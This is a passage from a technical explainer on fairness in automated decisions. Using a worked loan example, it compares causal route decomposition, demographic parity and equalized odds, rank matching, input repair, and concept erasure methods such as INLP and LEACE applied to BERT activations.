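Permitting a variable can make a fair system unfair. In another of their examples, a bank approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity. All the men have high salaries and high impulsivity, and all the women have low salaries and low impulsivity, so everyone gets a loan. Once the regulator permits salary, she must keep it low when she changes a female applicant's sex to male. Impulsivity then becomes high, and the bank refuses the loan. The effects of sex through salary and through impulsivity had cancelled out, but with salary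 held fixed, only the effect through impulsivity remains.

None of these definitions determines which variables should be permitted. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a state government that prefers graduates of prestigious universities for entry-level budget jobs because such graduates have done best in the past. The preference disadvantages African American applicants, and people may reasonably disagree about whether past performance is enough to justify it.

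### When permitted variables reveal the attribute

A reader of Armstrong's proposal objected that permitting many variables can defeat its purpose. If enough of them correlate with the forbidden attribute, a classifier can infer the attribute and behave as if it had been an input.

In the loan example, a low income multiplies the odds of belonging to B by 1.75. Suppose the lender permits five inputs that each multiply the odds by this factor and are independent of one another within each group. An applicant with all five traits has odds of about 16 to 1, or a 94% chance, of belonging to B. A classifier could penalise that combination and still pass Armstrong's test, because its output does not vary with group among people with the same permitted values. The regulator's proxy check would not catch this either, because it covers only inputs that she has not permitted.

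Armstrong conceded that the definition becomes nearly empty if the classifier uses many permitted variables in non-linear ways, but suggested that the perception of fairness would probably matter more. Linear classifiers can have the same problem, since in this example a simple formula that adds points for each trait would also estimate group membership. The lender therefore needs a short list of permitted variables, and should be able to justify the weight of each by what it contributes to predicting repayment.

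### Measuring each route

Before removing a route, an organisation needs to know how much influence passes along it. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, give formulas for the standard fairness model. V is the chosen variable, with values v₀ (advantaged) and v₁ (disadvantaged), W stands for the mediators, Z for the confounders and Y for the outcome or decision. Summing over all values of w and z,

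direct = Σ [P(y | v₁, w, z) − P(y | v₀, w, z)] P(w | v₀, z) P(z | v)

indirect = Σ P(y | v₀, w, z) [P(w | v₁, z) − P(w | v₀, z)] P(z | v)

spurious = Σ P(y | v₀, w, z) P(w | v₀, z) [P(z | v₁) − P(z | v₀)]

Each formula changes one thing and keeps the rest at the advantaged group's values. The formula for the direct effect changes V but leaves the mediators as they would be under v₀. The formula for the indirect effect changes only the mediators, and the one for the spurious effect changes only the mix of confounders. The final P(z | v) in the first two formulas selects the group the lender is asking about. The lender can estimate every term from ordinary records, provided there are no hidden common causes.

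In the loan example, with high income as v₀, the formulas give the same direct gap of 0.30 and indirect gap of 0.06 as before. The spurious effect is zero because group influences the score only through income.

A spurious effect can account for an entire gap. In an invented example from Zhang and Bareinboim, a company hires only people with a higher education, and education makes people less religious. The company ends up hiring only non-believers, although religion has no effect on its decisions. Removing the causal routes from religion to hiring would leave that gap unchanged.

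Decisions are harder to split up than scores, because a threshold makes the effect of one input depend on another. The lender approves all high earners and half of low earners, a gap of −50 points. The researchers' "causal explanation formula" divides such a gap in either of two ways:

gap = spurious(v₀→v₁) + indirect(v₀→v₁) − direct(v₁→v₀)

gap = direct(v₀→v₁) − spurious(v₁→v₀) − indirect(v₁→v₀)

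Missed payments account for none of the gap in the first version, because the lender would still approve all high earners if they had low earners' payment records. They account for 30 of the 50 points in the second version, because the lender would approve 80% of low earners instead of 50% if they had high earners' payment records. Both calculations are correct, so a lender that reports how much of a gap comes from a permitted route should also state which version it used.

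Groups can have nearly equal outcomes even when a variable has large effects. In one simulation by Zhang and Bareinboim, the groups' outcomes differed by less than one point because direct and indirect effects of about 80 points each offset one another. The same gap in error rates can also come from different causal routes. In *Equality of Opportunity in Classification* (2018), the same researchers construct one classifier of defendants that uses only race, one that uses only prior convictions, and one that uses only other demographic facts. All three produce the same gap in false alarms between Black and white defendants.

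### Correcting the mediators on unfair routes

Chiappa removes a route by correcting each person's inputs before scoring them. In an example based on census records, the chosen variable is sex. The direct effect of sex on predicted income is unfair, and so is its effect through marital status. Its effect through education is fair, except for any part that passes through marital status first. With sex coded 0 for men (the baseline) and 1 for women, a simplified linear version is

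marital status = m₀ + a × sex + background factors

education = e₀ + b × sex + c × marital status + background factors

The correction for a woman extends the three-step counterfactual computation from the previous section:

1. **Infer her background factors.** These are whatever the equations leave unexplained about her marital status and education.
2. **Correct marital status.** The method recomputes it without the term a × sex.
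3. **Correct education.** The method uses her corrected marital status but keeps the term b × sex, which represents a fair route.
4. **Compute the score.** The model uses the corrected inputs and treats her as a man only where sex affects the prediction directly.

In the loan example, suppose the lender permits the direct effect of income but wants to remove the route through missed payments, with high income as the reference. All high earners keep their scores, as do low earners with no missed payments. For a low earner with a missed payment, the lender has to estimate whether a higher income would have prevented it. Based on the types from the previous section, the applicant had a 40% chance of missing the payment anyway. The corrected score is 0.50 − 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.42.

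Removing only the direct effect is simpler. The lender averages out income and leaves payment records unchanged, which gives the earlier scores of 0.635 and 0.435.

| Applicant | Original | Direct effect removed | Route through missed payments removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, clean record | 0.80 | 0.635 | 0.80 |
| High income, missed payment | 0.60 | 0.435 | 0.60 |
| Low income, clean record | 0.50 | 0.635 | 0.50 |
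| Low income, missed payment | 0.30 | 0.435 | 0.42 |
| Approved in A | 80% | 68% | 80% |
| Approved in B | 65% | 59% | 65% |

Removing the route through missed payments changes no decision, because the resulting score of 0.42 is still below the threshold. If low income were the reference, the score of a high earner with a clean record would fall to 0.725, which would also change no decision.

The correction does not fully meet Chiappa's definition here, which requires each person's decision to match the one they would have received with the unfair route switched off. Of the low earners with a missed payment, 60% would have had a clean record with a high income, and the lender would have approved them with a score of 0.50. The lender still refuses them because it cannot tell them apart from the other 40%. The refusals also depend on the assumed types. If at least 7.5% of people would miss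 payments only with a high income, the corrected score would reach 0.45 and the lender would approve the whole group.

### Constraining the model during training

An earlier method, by Nabi and Shpitser, removes unfair routes during training. As Chiappa describes it, the developer fits the model while keeping the average effect along those routes within a small range. To make a prediction, the model averages over every mediator on an unfair route instead of using the person's own values.

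This discards useful information. If the lender removed the route through missed payments this way and left the rest of its model unchanged, all low earners would score 0.46 and all high earners 0.76. The lender would then approve everyone, including people who miss payments regardless of income. Chiappa's correction gives low earners the same average of 0.46 but keeps the difference between 0.50 and 0.42.

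Chiappa compared the two methods on the census records. An unrestricted model using the same columns was 82.7% accurate. Nabi and Shpitser's method was 73.8% accurate with a limit on unfairness too loose to have any effect, and 73.4% accurate with a strict limit. Almost all the loss therefore came from averaging over the mediators rather than from the fairness requirement.

Chiappa's own method uses a causal model to infer background factors, which may still contain information about sex if the model's equations are wrong. Chiappa therefore inferred them with neural networks and added a penalty when their distributions differed between men and women. A stronger penalty removes more of that information but lowers accuracy, which ranged from 81.2% to 73.4%. Chiappa considers the model fair at the setting that gives about 78% accuracy, because the distributions for men and women look similar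 there. That is a rather loose standard, since the experiment didn't measure how much unfair influence remained in the predictions. On German credit data, accuracy stayed at 76.0% at every setting, but the test covered only 300 people.

### The accuracy cost of each route

Plečko and Bareinboim's *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) built a general framework around the standard fairness model. Their later work, *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024), examines how much accuracy an organisation loses by removing each route. They require the effect along every removed route to be zero, and the effect along every other route to stay as large as it is in the real outcomes.

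Deleting a variable can violate the second requirement. Refitting the lender's model without income, for example, increases the effect through missed payments from 0.06 to 0.089. The averaged scores of 0.635 and 0.435 keep that effect at 0.06 and remove the direct effect. Their squared error of 0.228 is higher than the original 0.206, but it is the smallest possible for scores that are based on income and the payment record and meet both requirements.

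The requirements apply only to population averages, so they can produce odd results for individuals. Suppose the lender removes only the route through missed payments, with high income as the baseline. The most accurate scores that meet the requirements are 0.767 and 0.567 for high earners, and 0.427 for every low earner, whatever their payment record. The lender would then refuse all low earners, including those with a clean record. With low income as the baseline, no decision would change. Chiappa's correction changes no decision with either baseline.

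The extra error from removing a route also depends on which routes the organisation has already removed. Direct, indirect and spurious effects can be removed in six different orders, so Plečko and Bareinboim average the extra error over all six. For each route, they then divide the reduction in the gap between groups by this average to show how much the gap narrows per unit of extra error.

In a test on 2018 census data, a model predicted government employees' salaries, with sex as the protected attribute. Removing the indirect effect, through family status, education and work, reduced accuracy the most. Removing the direct effect reduced it less and gave the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy. On the COMPAS data, with race as the protected attribute, removing the indirect effect reduced the gap by about 5 points and lowered AUC by about 12%. Removing the spurious effect reduced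 the gap by 3 points and lowered AUC by 6%. Removing the direct effect barely lowered AUC because that effect played little part in the predictions.

By their ratio, the spurious effect is the best one to remove on COMPAS, but only narrowly, at about 0.50 compared with 0.42. They conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension. That is partly true by definition, since no restricted model can beat the best unrestricted one. The sizes of the losses are therefore more informative. Losing little accuracy by removing a route also isn't evidence that the route is unfair. An organisation can use the ratio to set priorities among routes it already objects to, but should not use it to decide which routes are objectionable.

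### Lam's model of alternative credit data

A proposal for credit scoring shows how much these methods depend on the assumed graph. Lam (2024), in *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference*, wants lenders to use information such as ZIP codes and education without letting it stand in for race. In Lam's graph, race affects default only through creditworthiness, which traditional credit data measure but nobody can observe fully. ZIP code and education affect creditworthiness, and they are also linked to it because race influences all three. Lam wants to keep the effect on creditworthiness and remove the link through race. Names, hair length and musical taste have no effect on creditworthiness, so Lam would have lenders leave them out.

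The method holds race fixed by training a model with race as an input and then scoring every applicant as White. Like averaging, it cannot handle inputs that rarely occur in one group, such as a degree from a historically Black college.

Lam tested the method on a US survey of mortgage borrowers, using three models. The first used every input, including race. The second left out race and 89 of the 1,012 inputs because they correlated with being Black. The third was trained on every input but scored everyone as White, and it recovered most of the accuracy that the second had lost. But this doesn't show that the causal method caused the improvement, because the third model also used the 89 inputs that the second left out. A model with those inputs but without race would have been a better comparison. Lam also expects the method to expand credit for underserved groups, but reports only accuracy,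 not approvals by race.

The assumption about traditional credit data matters even more. Lam treats these data as free of proxy effects because they measure creditworthiness. But if a credit score undervalues repayments that minority borrowers make more often, as in the earlier example of finance-company loans, the traditional data would also be a proxy for race. The graph would then need an arrow from race to the credit data that bypasses creditworthiness. Lam acknowledges that historical discrimination may bias traditional data, but the main graph has no such arrow. Anyone who added it would also have to correct the traditional data.

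The lender's correction for missed payments depends just as much on the assumed causes. If high earners had cleaner records because they were more careful, not because they earned more, the lender's data could look exactly the same, but a higher income would have prevented none of the missed payments. There would then be no causal route from income to missed payments to remove, and a low earner with a missed payment would stay at 0.30 instead of rising to 0.42.

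## Matching score distributions across values of the variable

A lender that corrects scores along causal routes has to defend a causal graph, but another family of methods needs no graph. These methods only require decisions to be statistically independent of the chosen variable. If that variable is income, knowing an applicant's income would not help anyone guess whether the lender approved the loan. *Wrong side of the tracks* (DeDeo, 2016) proposed an early version that degrades predictions until they no longer correlate with a protected variable, while losing as little accuracy as possible.

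DeDeo regarded removing correlations as a brute-force fix for the near term, because people who argue about whether a decision is just usually want to know what caused it. A scholarship committee might count physical fitness as a sign of persistence, but not if fitness mostly reflects whether an applicant grew up near a playground. A method that removes correlations treats both cases the same way.

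### Equal approval rates and equal error rates

With D = 1 for an approval and V for the chosen variable, demographic parity requires that

P(D = 1 | V = v) is the same for every v

The lender's original classifier fails this test for income, because it approves all high earners and only 50% of low earners.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to demographic parity. A lender could satisfy it by choosing good risks in one group and careless picks in the other, as long as the percentages match. And if the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity rules out even a perfect forecast that approves exactly the people who will repay. They propose equalized odds instead, which compares people with the same outcome Y:

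P(D = 1 | Y = y, V = v) is the same for every v, both for y = 1 and for y = 0

Applicants who would repay must then be approved at the same rate in every group, and so must applicants who would default. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires this only for applicants who would repay. The original classifier fails both because it approves every high earner, but only 62.5% of low earners who would repay and 42% of low earners who would default.

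### Separate thresholds and lotteries

The simplest way to equalise approval rates is to give each group its own threshold, though the law often restricts this for protected attributes. In the loan example, separate thresholds can equalise the rates only by approving everyone or no one, because each group has only two possible scores. A threshold can approve 0%, 80% or 100% of high earners, and 0%, 50% or 100% of low earners.

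Hardt and colleagues use a lottery to reach rates that a single threshold per group can't. They set two thresholds for each group, approving loan applicants who score above the higher one, rejecting those below the lower one, and approving those in between with a fixed probability. If scores vary continuously, one threshold per group is enough for demographic parity or equal opportunity. Equalized odds usually still needs a lottery because it requires both true positive and false positive rates to match across groups.

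To compare the costs, suppose the lender earns 0.55 on each repaid loan and loses 0.45 on each default, so it breaks even at its threshold score of 0.45. Its expected profit on a loan is then the applicant's original score minus 0.45. The table shows the most profitable rule of each kind, with income as the chosen variable. All four rules approve everyone with a clean record.

| Requirement | High earners with a missed payment | Low earners with a missed payment | Approved, high / low income | Profit kept |
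|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | Approve all | Refuse all | 100% / 50% | 100% |
| Demographic parity | Refuse all | Approve 60% | 80% / 80% | 75% |
| Equal opportunity | Refuse all | Approve 58% | 80% / 79% | 76% |
| Equalized odds | Approve all | Approve all | 100% / 100% | 73% |

Under demographic parity, a high earner with a missed payment has no chance of a loan, although 60% of such people would repay. A low earner with the same record has a 60% chance of a loan, although only 30% of such people would repay. Hardt and colleagues object to a similar outcome, but equal opportunity gives applicants almost the same chances here. The way to satisfy equalized odds with the smallest loss here is to stop selecting among applicants.

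A lender can also equalise error rates when a vendor supplies only yes-or-no decisions. The lender chooses four probabilities of approval, one for each combination of the old decision and the applicant's group. Both error rates are linear in these probabilities, so linear programming can find the ones that minimise the lender's expected loss.

In a lending example, the chosen variable is whether an applicant belongs to group A or group B. The original classifier approves 90% of applicants in A who would repay and 64% of those who would default. In B, it approves 79% and 50%. The cheapest correction randomly reverses 8% of approvals in A and 16% of refusals in B. The lender then approves 83% of applicants who would repay and 58% of those who would default in both groups, and keeps 92% of its profit.

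If the lender also has the scores, it can keep 95%. It leaves B's decisions alone and adds enough mistakes to A's to make the error rates equal. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that equalized odds makes a classifier as inaccurate for everyone as it is for the group that is hardest to predict. They see an advantage in this, because poor predictions then hurt the company and give it a reason to collect better data.

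They tested the rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. They defined default as falling at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months, and assumed the lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
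| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With one threshold, Black people who would not default had a much harder time qualifying for loans than others, and under demographic parity the reverse was true. The profit figures are only illustrative, because at the usual cut-off score of 620, about 18% of people default on some account but only about 2% default on a given new loan. The rules also don't always rank in the same order, since equalized odds costs the most in the loan example.

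Like Armstrong's test, equalized odds cannot show why a score differs between groups. In an example from Hardt and colleagues, one lender bases its score partly on a proxy for race, and another uses only wealth, which differs by race but fully determines the chance of repayment. Race, score and repayment are related in the same way for both lenders, so equalized odds gives the same result for both, though many people would object only to the first. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend treating a violation as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness.

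### Matching ranks

Separate thresholds equalise approvals at one cut-off. To get equal rates at any cut-off, the lender has to give the scores themselves the same distribution at every income. Optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost, provides a way to do this. If the cost is the squared change in each score, the best solution keeps everyone's rank within their own group and replaces their score with the average of the scores at that rank in all groups:

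g(s, v) = Σ_v′ P(v′) Q_v′(F_v(s))

F_v(s) is the share of people with value v who score s or less, which gives the person's rank. Q_v′ gives the score at that rank among people with value v′, and P(v′) is the size of that group.

In the loan example, 45% of applicants have a high income and 55% a low one, so the new scores are

| Rank within own income level | High earner's score | Low earner's score | New score |
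|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 20% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.435 |
| Next 30% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.525 |
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.635 |

These are the scores that the three background types received earlier, when the lender was assumed to know who always misses payments, who misses them only on a low income and who never does. This time the lender does not need to know the types, but it has to break ties at random. Low earners with a missed payment all have the same original score and fill the bottom half of the ranks at their income, so a random 40% of them get 0.435 and the other 60% get 0.525.

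At the threshold of 0.45, the lender approves 80% of applicants at each income level, and therefore 80% of A and 80% of B. These decisions are the same as under the demographic parity lottery in the first table, because the new score minus 0.45 is the lender's average profit from lending to everyone at that rank, whatever their income. Approving only the ranks where this profit is positive is the most profitable rule with equal approval rates.

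Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, use a simpler version, which gives each person the score at the same rank in the whole population. If scores are normally distributed, this only requires each group's mean and standard deviation:

new score = overall mean + overall s.d. × (old score − group mean) / group s.d.

The rank version leaves the overall distribution of scores unchanged. The lender would therefore still approve 72.5% of applicants overall, but now it would approve the same percentage at each income level. It would keep 71% of its profit, compared with 75% when it averages the scores at each rank.

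### Whether equal distributions amount to counterfactual fairness

Since rank matching reproduces the scores of the three types, it may seem to achieve counterfactual fairness without a causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter argue that the two requirements are basically equivalent. Their argument has two halves:

- **From counterfactual fairness to demographic parity.** A counterfactually fair prediction depends only on background factors, and those factors are independent of the protected attribute. The prediction must then be independent of the attribute too.
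- **From demographic parity to counterfactual fairness.** Take any prediction that satisfies demographic parity and declare the prediction itself to be the person's background factor. It is independent of the attribute, as a background factor should be, and imagining a different attribute leaves it unchanged.

Silva (2024), who helped to develop counterfactual fairness, rejects the second half in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. A background factor is supposed to be a cause of the person's characteristics, and labelling a number a background factor doesn't make it a cause. Silva gives a counterexample with normally distributed test scores. Each person has one score they would get in group 0 and another they would get in group 1, and the two scores have correlation ρ. The prediction is the person's actual score, measured in standard deviations from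 their group's mean. Its distribution is the same in both groups, so demographic parity holds.

If someone's prediction is 2, their prediction in the other group would average 2ρ, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). If ρ is 0.5, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.87. The prediction stays at 2 only if ρ is 1. As with the mix of background types, we can't learn ρ from any data.

The lender's lottery is another counterexample:

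| Type | Chance of approval on a high income | Chance of approval on a low income |
|---|---|---|
| Always misses payments | 0% | 60% |
| Misses only on a low income | 100% | 60% |
| Never misses payments | 100% | 100% |

Approval rates are 80% at both incomes, but for half of all applicants the chance of a loan depends on their income. Rosenblatt and Witter's construction would let the lender treat each applicant's lottery draw as a characteristic of that applicant. The rule would then pass, even though the draw corresponds to nothing in the applicant's life.

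Matching ranks achieves counterfactual fairness under two strong assumptions: every person must keep the same rank if the chosen variable changes, and the lender must be able to observe that rank exactly. Silva's example meets both assumptions if ρ is 1, as implied by a model with one background factor shared by both groups. The loan example violates the second assumption because the lender cannot tell two of the types apart. It would also violate the first if some people missed payments only when they had a high income.

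The other half of the argument holds when the prediction uses only background factors that are independent of the variable. Kusner and colleagues gave similar conditions in an appendix to their original paper. This half of the argument fails if the prediction uses a cause of the variable. For example, the earlier rule that gave everyone in A a score of 0.616 and everyone in B a score of 0.508 was counterfactually fair with respect to income. Yet high earners would average 0.580 and low earners 0.547, because a larger share of high earners belong to A.

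Silva makes the better argument about what the two terms mean. Rosenblatt and Witter accept an earlier proof that demographic parity need not give counterfactual fairness for a specified causal model. Their claim that the two are equivalent holds only when they can choose the model afterwards, which a regulator who wants to know what would have happened to an applicant cannot accept. Their paper still offers a practical test. If a prediction is supposed to depend only on independent background factors but its distribution differs between groups, something has gone wrong.

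They applied this test to law school records, with race and sex as the protected attributes. The error in predicting first-year grades was 0.881 for an unrestricted model, and 0.919 and 0.921 for their two rank-matching methods. They also tried two causal methods from Kusner and colleagues. The one that used an inferred "knowledge" variable passed the test with an error of 0.936, while the one that used the residuals of grades and exam scores had a lower error of 0.908 but failed.

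Rosenblatt and Witter conclude that their methods beat the existing ones, but the second causal method was more accurate than theirs, so their conclusion holds only if demographic parity is required. Silva adds that Rosenblatt and Witter's third comparison method used every input except race and sex, and that Kusner and colleagues did not propose this method.

Rosenblatt and Witter also favour rank matching because it preserves the order of people within each group. They argue that if one Black student does better than another under the same unfair conditions, that student should also do better without those conditions. This argument is easy to explain to applicants, but it assumes that the conditions affected both students equally. That assumption can fail in lending, for example, where a borrower who missed a payment only for lack of money would overtake one who always misses payments if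 both had high incomes.

In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) look for a link between counterfactual fairness and group measures in the causal setting. Group measures are less intuitive than counterfactual fairness, but they are observable in ordinary data.

Generali Lince and colleagues also find that demographic parity across whole groups is not enough. Their definition of fairness amounts to parity at each level of ability. In one simulation, ability raises a feature in one group and lowers it in the other, so high values in one group should be matched with low values in the other. Matching ranks across whole groups instead pairs high values with high values, and it left a quarter of the original counterfactual unfairness. Matching within ability levels removed all of it, but the error was 18% higher.

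Their method has a cube-root rate because of a trade-off in how finely it divides people into ability bands. With n people and L bands, treating everyone in a band as equally able adds an error proportional to 1/L, while having few people in each band adds an error proportional to √(L/n). These errors balance when L grows with the cube root of n, and both unfairness and the extra prediction error then shrink at a rate of about n^(−1/3).

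### When earlier decisions changed the outcomes

Equalized odds relies on recorded outcomes, which earlier decisions may have influenced. Mishler and colleagues give the example of a school district that wants to predict which students will fail without a tutor. Its records include students who passed because they had one. A model trained on recorded results treats these students as if they never needed help.

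In the simulation, 60% of minority students who need a tutor already have one, compared with 40% of majority students. The prediction tool satisfies equalized odds on recorded results, flagging 80% of students who failed and 10% of those who passed in each group. If tutoring prevents failure for half of the students who need and receive it, the tool flags only 59% of minority students who need a tutor and 66% of majority students who do. A district that assigned tutors using only the tool would therefore tutor slightly fewer of the minority students who need it than before.

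Their alternative, counterfactual equalized odds, replaces the recorded outcome with Y⁰, the outcome that would have followed without the intervention. "Counterfactual" here refers to a different decision about the same person, not a different race or sex. Like Hardt and colleagues, they flip some of the tool's predictions at random, using a linear program to find the probability of each flip. The district can also allow a small difference in error rates to avoid making the tool useless.

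Since Y⁰ is unknown for students who had a tutor, the method estimates it by combining a model that predicts outcomes without a tutor with one that predicts who gets a tutor. The two models' errors multiply, so if each shrinks with the fourth root of the number of records, their product shrinks with the square root, which is generally as fast as the error of such estimates can shrink.

The method assumes that nothing unrecorded affects both the decision and the outcome, and that every kind of student had some chance of going without a tutor. A lender instead needs every kind of applicant to have had some chance of approval, because it observes repayment only for applicants it approved. The lender in the example refused every low earner with a missed payment, so it cannot tell from its own records how many would have repaid. To use a method like this, it would first have to approve some of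 them at random or find out how they handled loans elsewhere.

### Changing the inputs of one group

Flipping decisions affects every group, and in the rank-matching example it cost some high earners their loans. Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2019), in *Repairing without Retraining*, alter only the inputs of the worse-off group and then submit them to the unchanged model. The method has three steps:

1. **Estimate each record's influence.** For every person in the worse-off group, the method calculates how much the gap between groups would change if there were more people like them.
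2. **Reweight the group.** It gives more weight to records that narrow the gap, draws a new sample and repeats until the gap stops shrinking.
3. **Move the inputs.** It uses optimal transport to turn the group's real inputs into the new mix with as little change as possible. People with the same inputs may receive different altered versions at random.

Copying the better-off group's mix of inputs can make the difference between groups larger. In an invented example, the false alarm rates of two groups differed by 25 percentage points, and copying would have widened the difference to 44. The method found a mix that removed the difference.

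On census records, the original model predicted a high income for 30% of men and 13% of women. The repair raised the figure for women to 31%, but it made the model much worse at ranking women by income, with its AUC among them falling from 0.895 to 0.758. A second repair aimed only to equalise how often the model overlooked people with high incomes. It lowered the rate for women from 64% to 48%, the same as for men, and AUC fell only to 0.880. The researchers describe the effect on accuracy as minor, which is fair for the second repair but not for the first. On the COMPAS data, a repair of the second kind closed only about a third of the gap in how often the model missed reoffenders.

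The altered inputs can misdescribe people. To equalise the predictions, the repair raised the share of women recorded as married from 18% to 39%, so it would record some unmarried women as married. Users can penalise such changes, but this may leave more of the gap in predictions.

Wang and colleagues also warn that random repairs work poorly for loans, because refused applicants could reapply until they get a better draw. The warning applies to every randomized method in this section. A lender could keep each applicant's first draw on file, but it would still have to tell some people that it refused them by chance.

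### Deciding without knowing the variable

Most of these methods need each person's value of the chosen variable at the time of the decision. The lender knows every applicant's income, but many organisations do not know, or may not ask, an applicant's race. Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2023), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, estimate the probability of belonging to each group from the other inputs. They then calculate a bias score for each case:

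bias score = how strongly the inputs point to one group / confidence in the original decision

For demographic parity, one method reverses the decisions whose bias scores pass a threshold, because reversing these narrows the gap between groups most for each unit of accuracy lost. Equalized odds needs two bias scores and a linear rule that combines them. If the inputs reveal the group exactly, the method for equal opportunity reduces to a separate threshold for each group.

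Suppose the lender wants equal approval rates for groups A and B but does not know which group each applicant belongs to. When the bias scores are calculated using profit instead of accuracy, they are 4.4 for refusing a high earner with a missed payment, 3.6 for approving a low earner with a missed payment, and 1.9 for refusing a high earner with a clean record. Refusing high earners with a missed payment narrows the gap in approval rates from 15 percentage points to 9. Approving 60% of low earners with a missed payment closes the remaining gap.

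This is the same lottery as before, and it costs a quarter of the profit. Group is related to the inputs only through income, so a lender that cannot see group can equalise A and B only by equalising high and low earners. If it could see group, it would match ranks between A and B directly by refusing three quarters of the low earners in A with a clean record. It would keep 98% of its profit, and nobody in B would gain a loan.

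### Limiting how many decisions change

Equalising approval rates across incomes changes 25.5% of the lender's decisions. An organisation whose experts have already checked the old model may not want to repeat that work. In *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates*, Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2025) therefore look for the most accurate new model that meets a fairness target and changes no more than a chosen share p of decisions. Their algorithm, COMMOD, learns the new predictions together with an explanation of how the new model differs from the old one, so that people can understand the changes. It works with any kind of original model and needs the sensitive attribute only during training. The researchers report accuracy and fairness similar to those of other methods, with fewer changed predictions.

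A strict limit on how many decisions may change can make demographic parity unreachable. Even if the lender ignored profit, it would have to change at least 22.5% of decisions to equalise approval rates across incomes, so it could not do so under a 10% limit.

Di Gennaro and colleagues also prove that, when a fixed number of changes is too few to reach parity, the best ratio between two groups' approval rates comes from using all of them either to approve more people in the disadvantaged group or to refuse more in the advantaged one. In the loan example, the ratio of B's rate to A's starts at 65/80, or 0.81. Five more approvals per 100 people in B raise it to 0.875, while five more refusals per 100 in A raise it to 0.867. They note that the result ignores accuracy. For the lender, each extra approval in B would lose 0.15 and each extra refusal in A only 0.05, so the option that improves the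 ratio more loses three times as much.

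## Removing the variable from inside a neural network

The methods described so far change either a table of inputs or the final scores. Suppose the lender also asks each applicant for a letter and uses a neural network to score it. A letter has no income column, so the lender has nothing to delete or hold constant. But the network may infer income from a mention of night shifts or a second home, and base its score on the inferred income. Photographs raise the same problem, as do résumés without names. An organisation with access to the network can instead try to remove the variable from its internal calculations.

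### Activations, directions and probes

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another. The smaller version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, represents each word or piece of a word as 768 numbers at every layer. A classifier built on BERT often just takes a weighted sum of the last layer's numbers.

Each list of 768 numbers is a point in a 768-dimensional space, and networks often represent a concept as a direction in that space. For example, biographies of women may lie further along some direction, on average, than biographies of men. To find such a direction, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a variable from the activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, and its weights give the direction.

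Like Navya and colleagues' test for gender, a successful probe shows that the information is available, not that the network uses it. For example, probes detect parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, best in BERT's earlier layers. But *LEACE* (2023), which introduced the main erasure method covered here, found that erasing this information damages BERT's predictions most in layer 11, near the end.

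### Projecting out one direction at a time

An early method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), repeats three steps:

1. **Train a linear probe** for the variable, which gives a direction w.
2. **Remove that direction.** Each activation vector h becomes h − (w·h / w·w) w, so the probe now gives the same answer for everyone.
3. **Train a new probe** on the result, and stop when it does no better than guessing.

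Repeating the removal can destroy a lot of useful information. For example, the lender's two original inputs, income and payment record, can serve as a tiny set of activations. The first probe for income puts all its weight on the income input, so the first round removes that input. The second probe predicts income from missed payments, so the second round removes the payment record too, and every applicant then gets the same score.

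The same thing happens on a larger scale in BERT. *LEACE* reports a test in which 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions to erase part-of-speech information, but a probe could still predict parts of speech better than chance. The paper's own method removed only 17 dimensions.

### LEACE

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, calculates the whole edit at once:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

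Here x is an activation vector and μ is the average vector. W is a "whitening" matrix, which rescales the activations to be uncorrelated and have equal variance, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. P projects onto the directions in which the whitened activations are correlated with the variable. For a yes-or-no variable, the only such direction runs between the two groups' averages. The edit whitens each vector, finds its component along that direction, converts the component back to the original scale and subtracts it from the original vector.

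After the edit, every group has the same average activation vector. *LEACE* proves that no linear probe can do better than giving everyone the same answer, under any convex measure of error, exactly when these averages are equal. Under such a measure, a linear probe's average error is at least as large as it would be if each person's activations were replaced by their group's average. If the averages are equal, this replacement gives everyone the same activations, so the probe gives everyone the same answer. Of all linear edits that make the averages equal, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change to the activations.

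In the loan example, LEACE sets the income input to its average of 0.45 for everyone. It also shifts the payment record, coded 1 for a missed payment, up by 0.165 for high earners and down by 0.135 for low earners, so that both groups average 0.365. The lender then applies its old formula:

| Applicant | Edited payment record | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, clean record | 0.165 | 0.602 | Approve |
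| High income, missed payment | 1.165 | 0.402 | Refuse |
| Low income, clean record | −0.135 | 0.662 | Approve |
| Low income, missed payment | 0.865 | 0.462 | Approve |

High and low earners now have the same average score, 0.562, but the lender approves 80% of high earners and 100% of low earners. *LEACE* describes the guarantee as statistical parity for every linear classifier. That is true of average scores but not of decisions made with a threshold.

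*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guarantee also covers only the data used to calculate the edit. New applicants may differ slightly from those in the data. The lender needs to know people's incomes to calculate the edit, but not to apply it to new letters.

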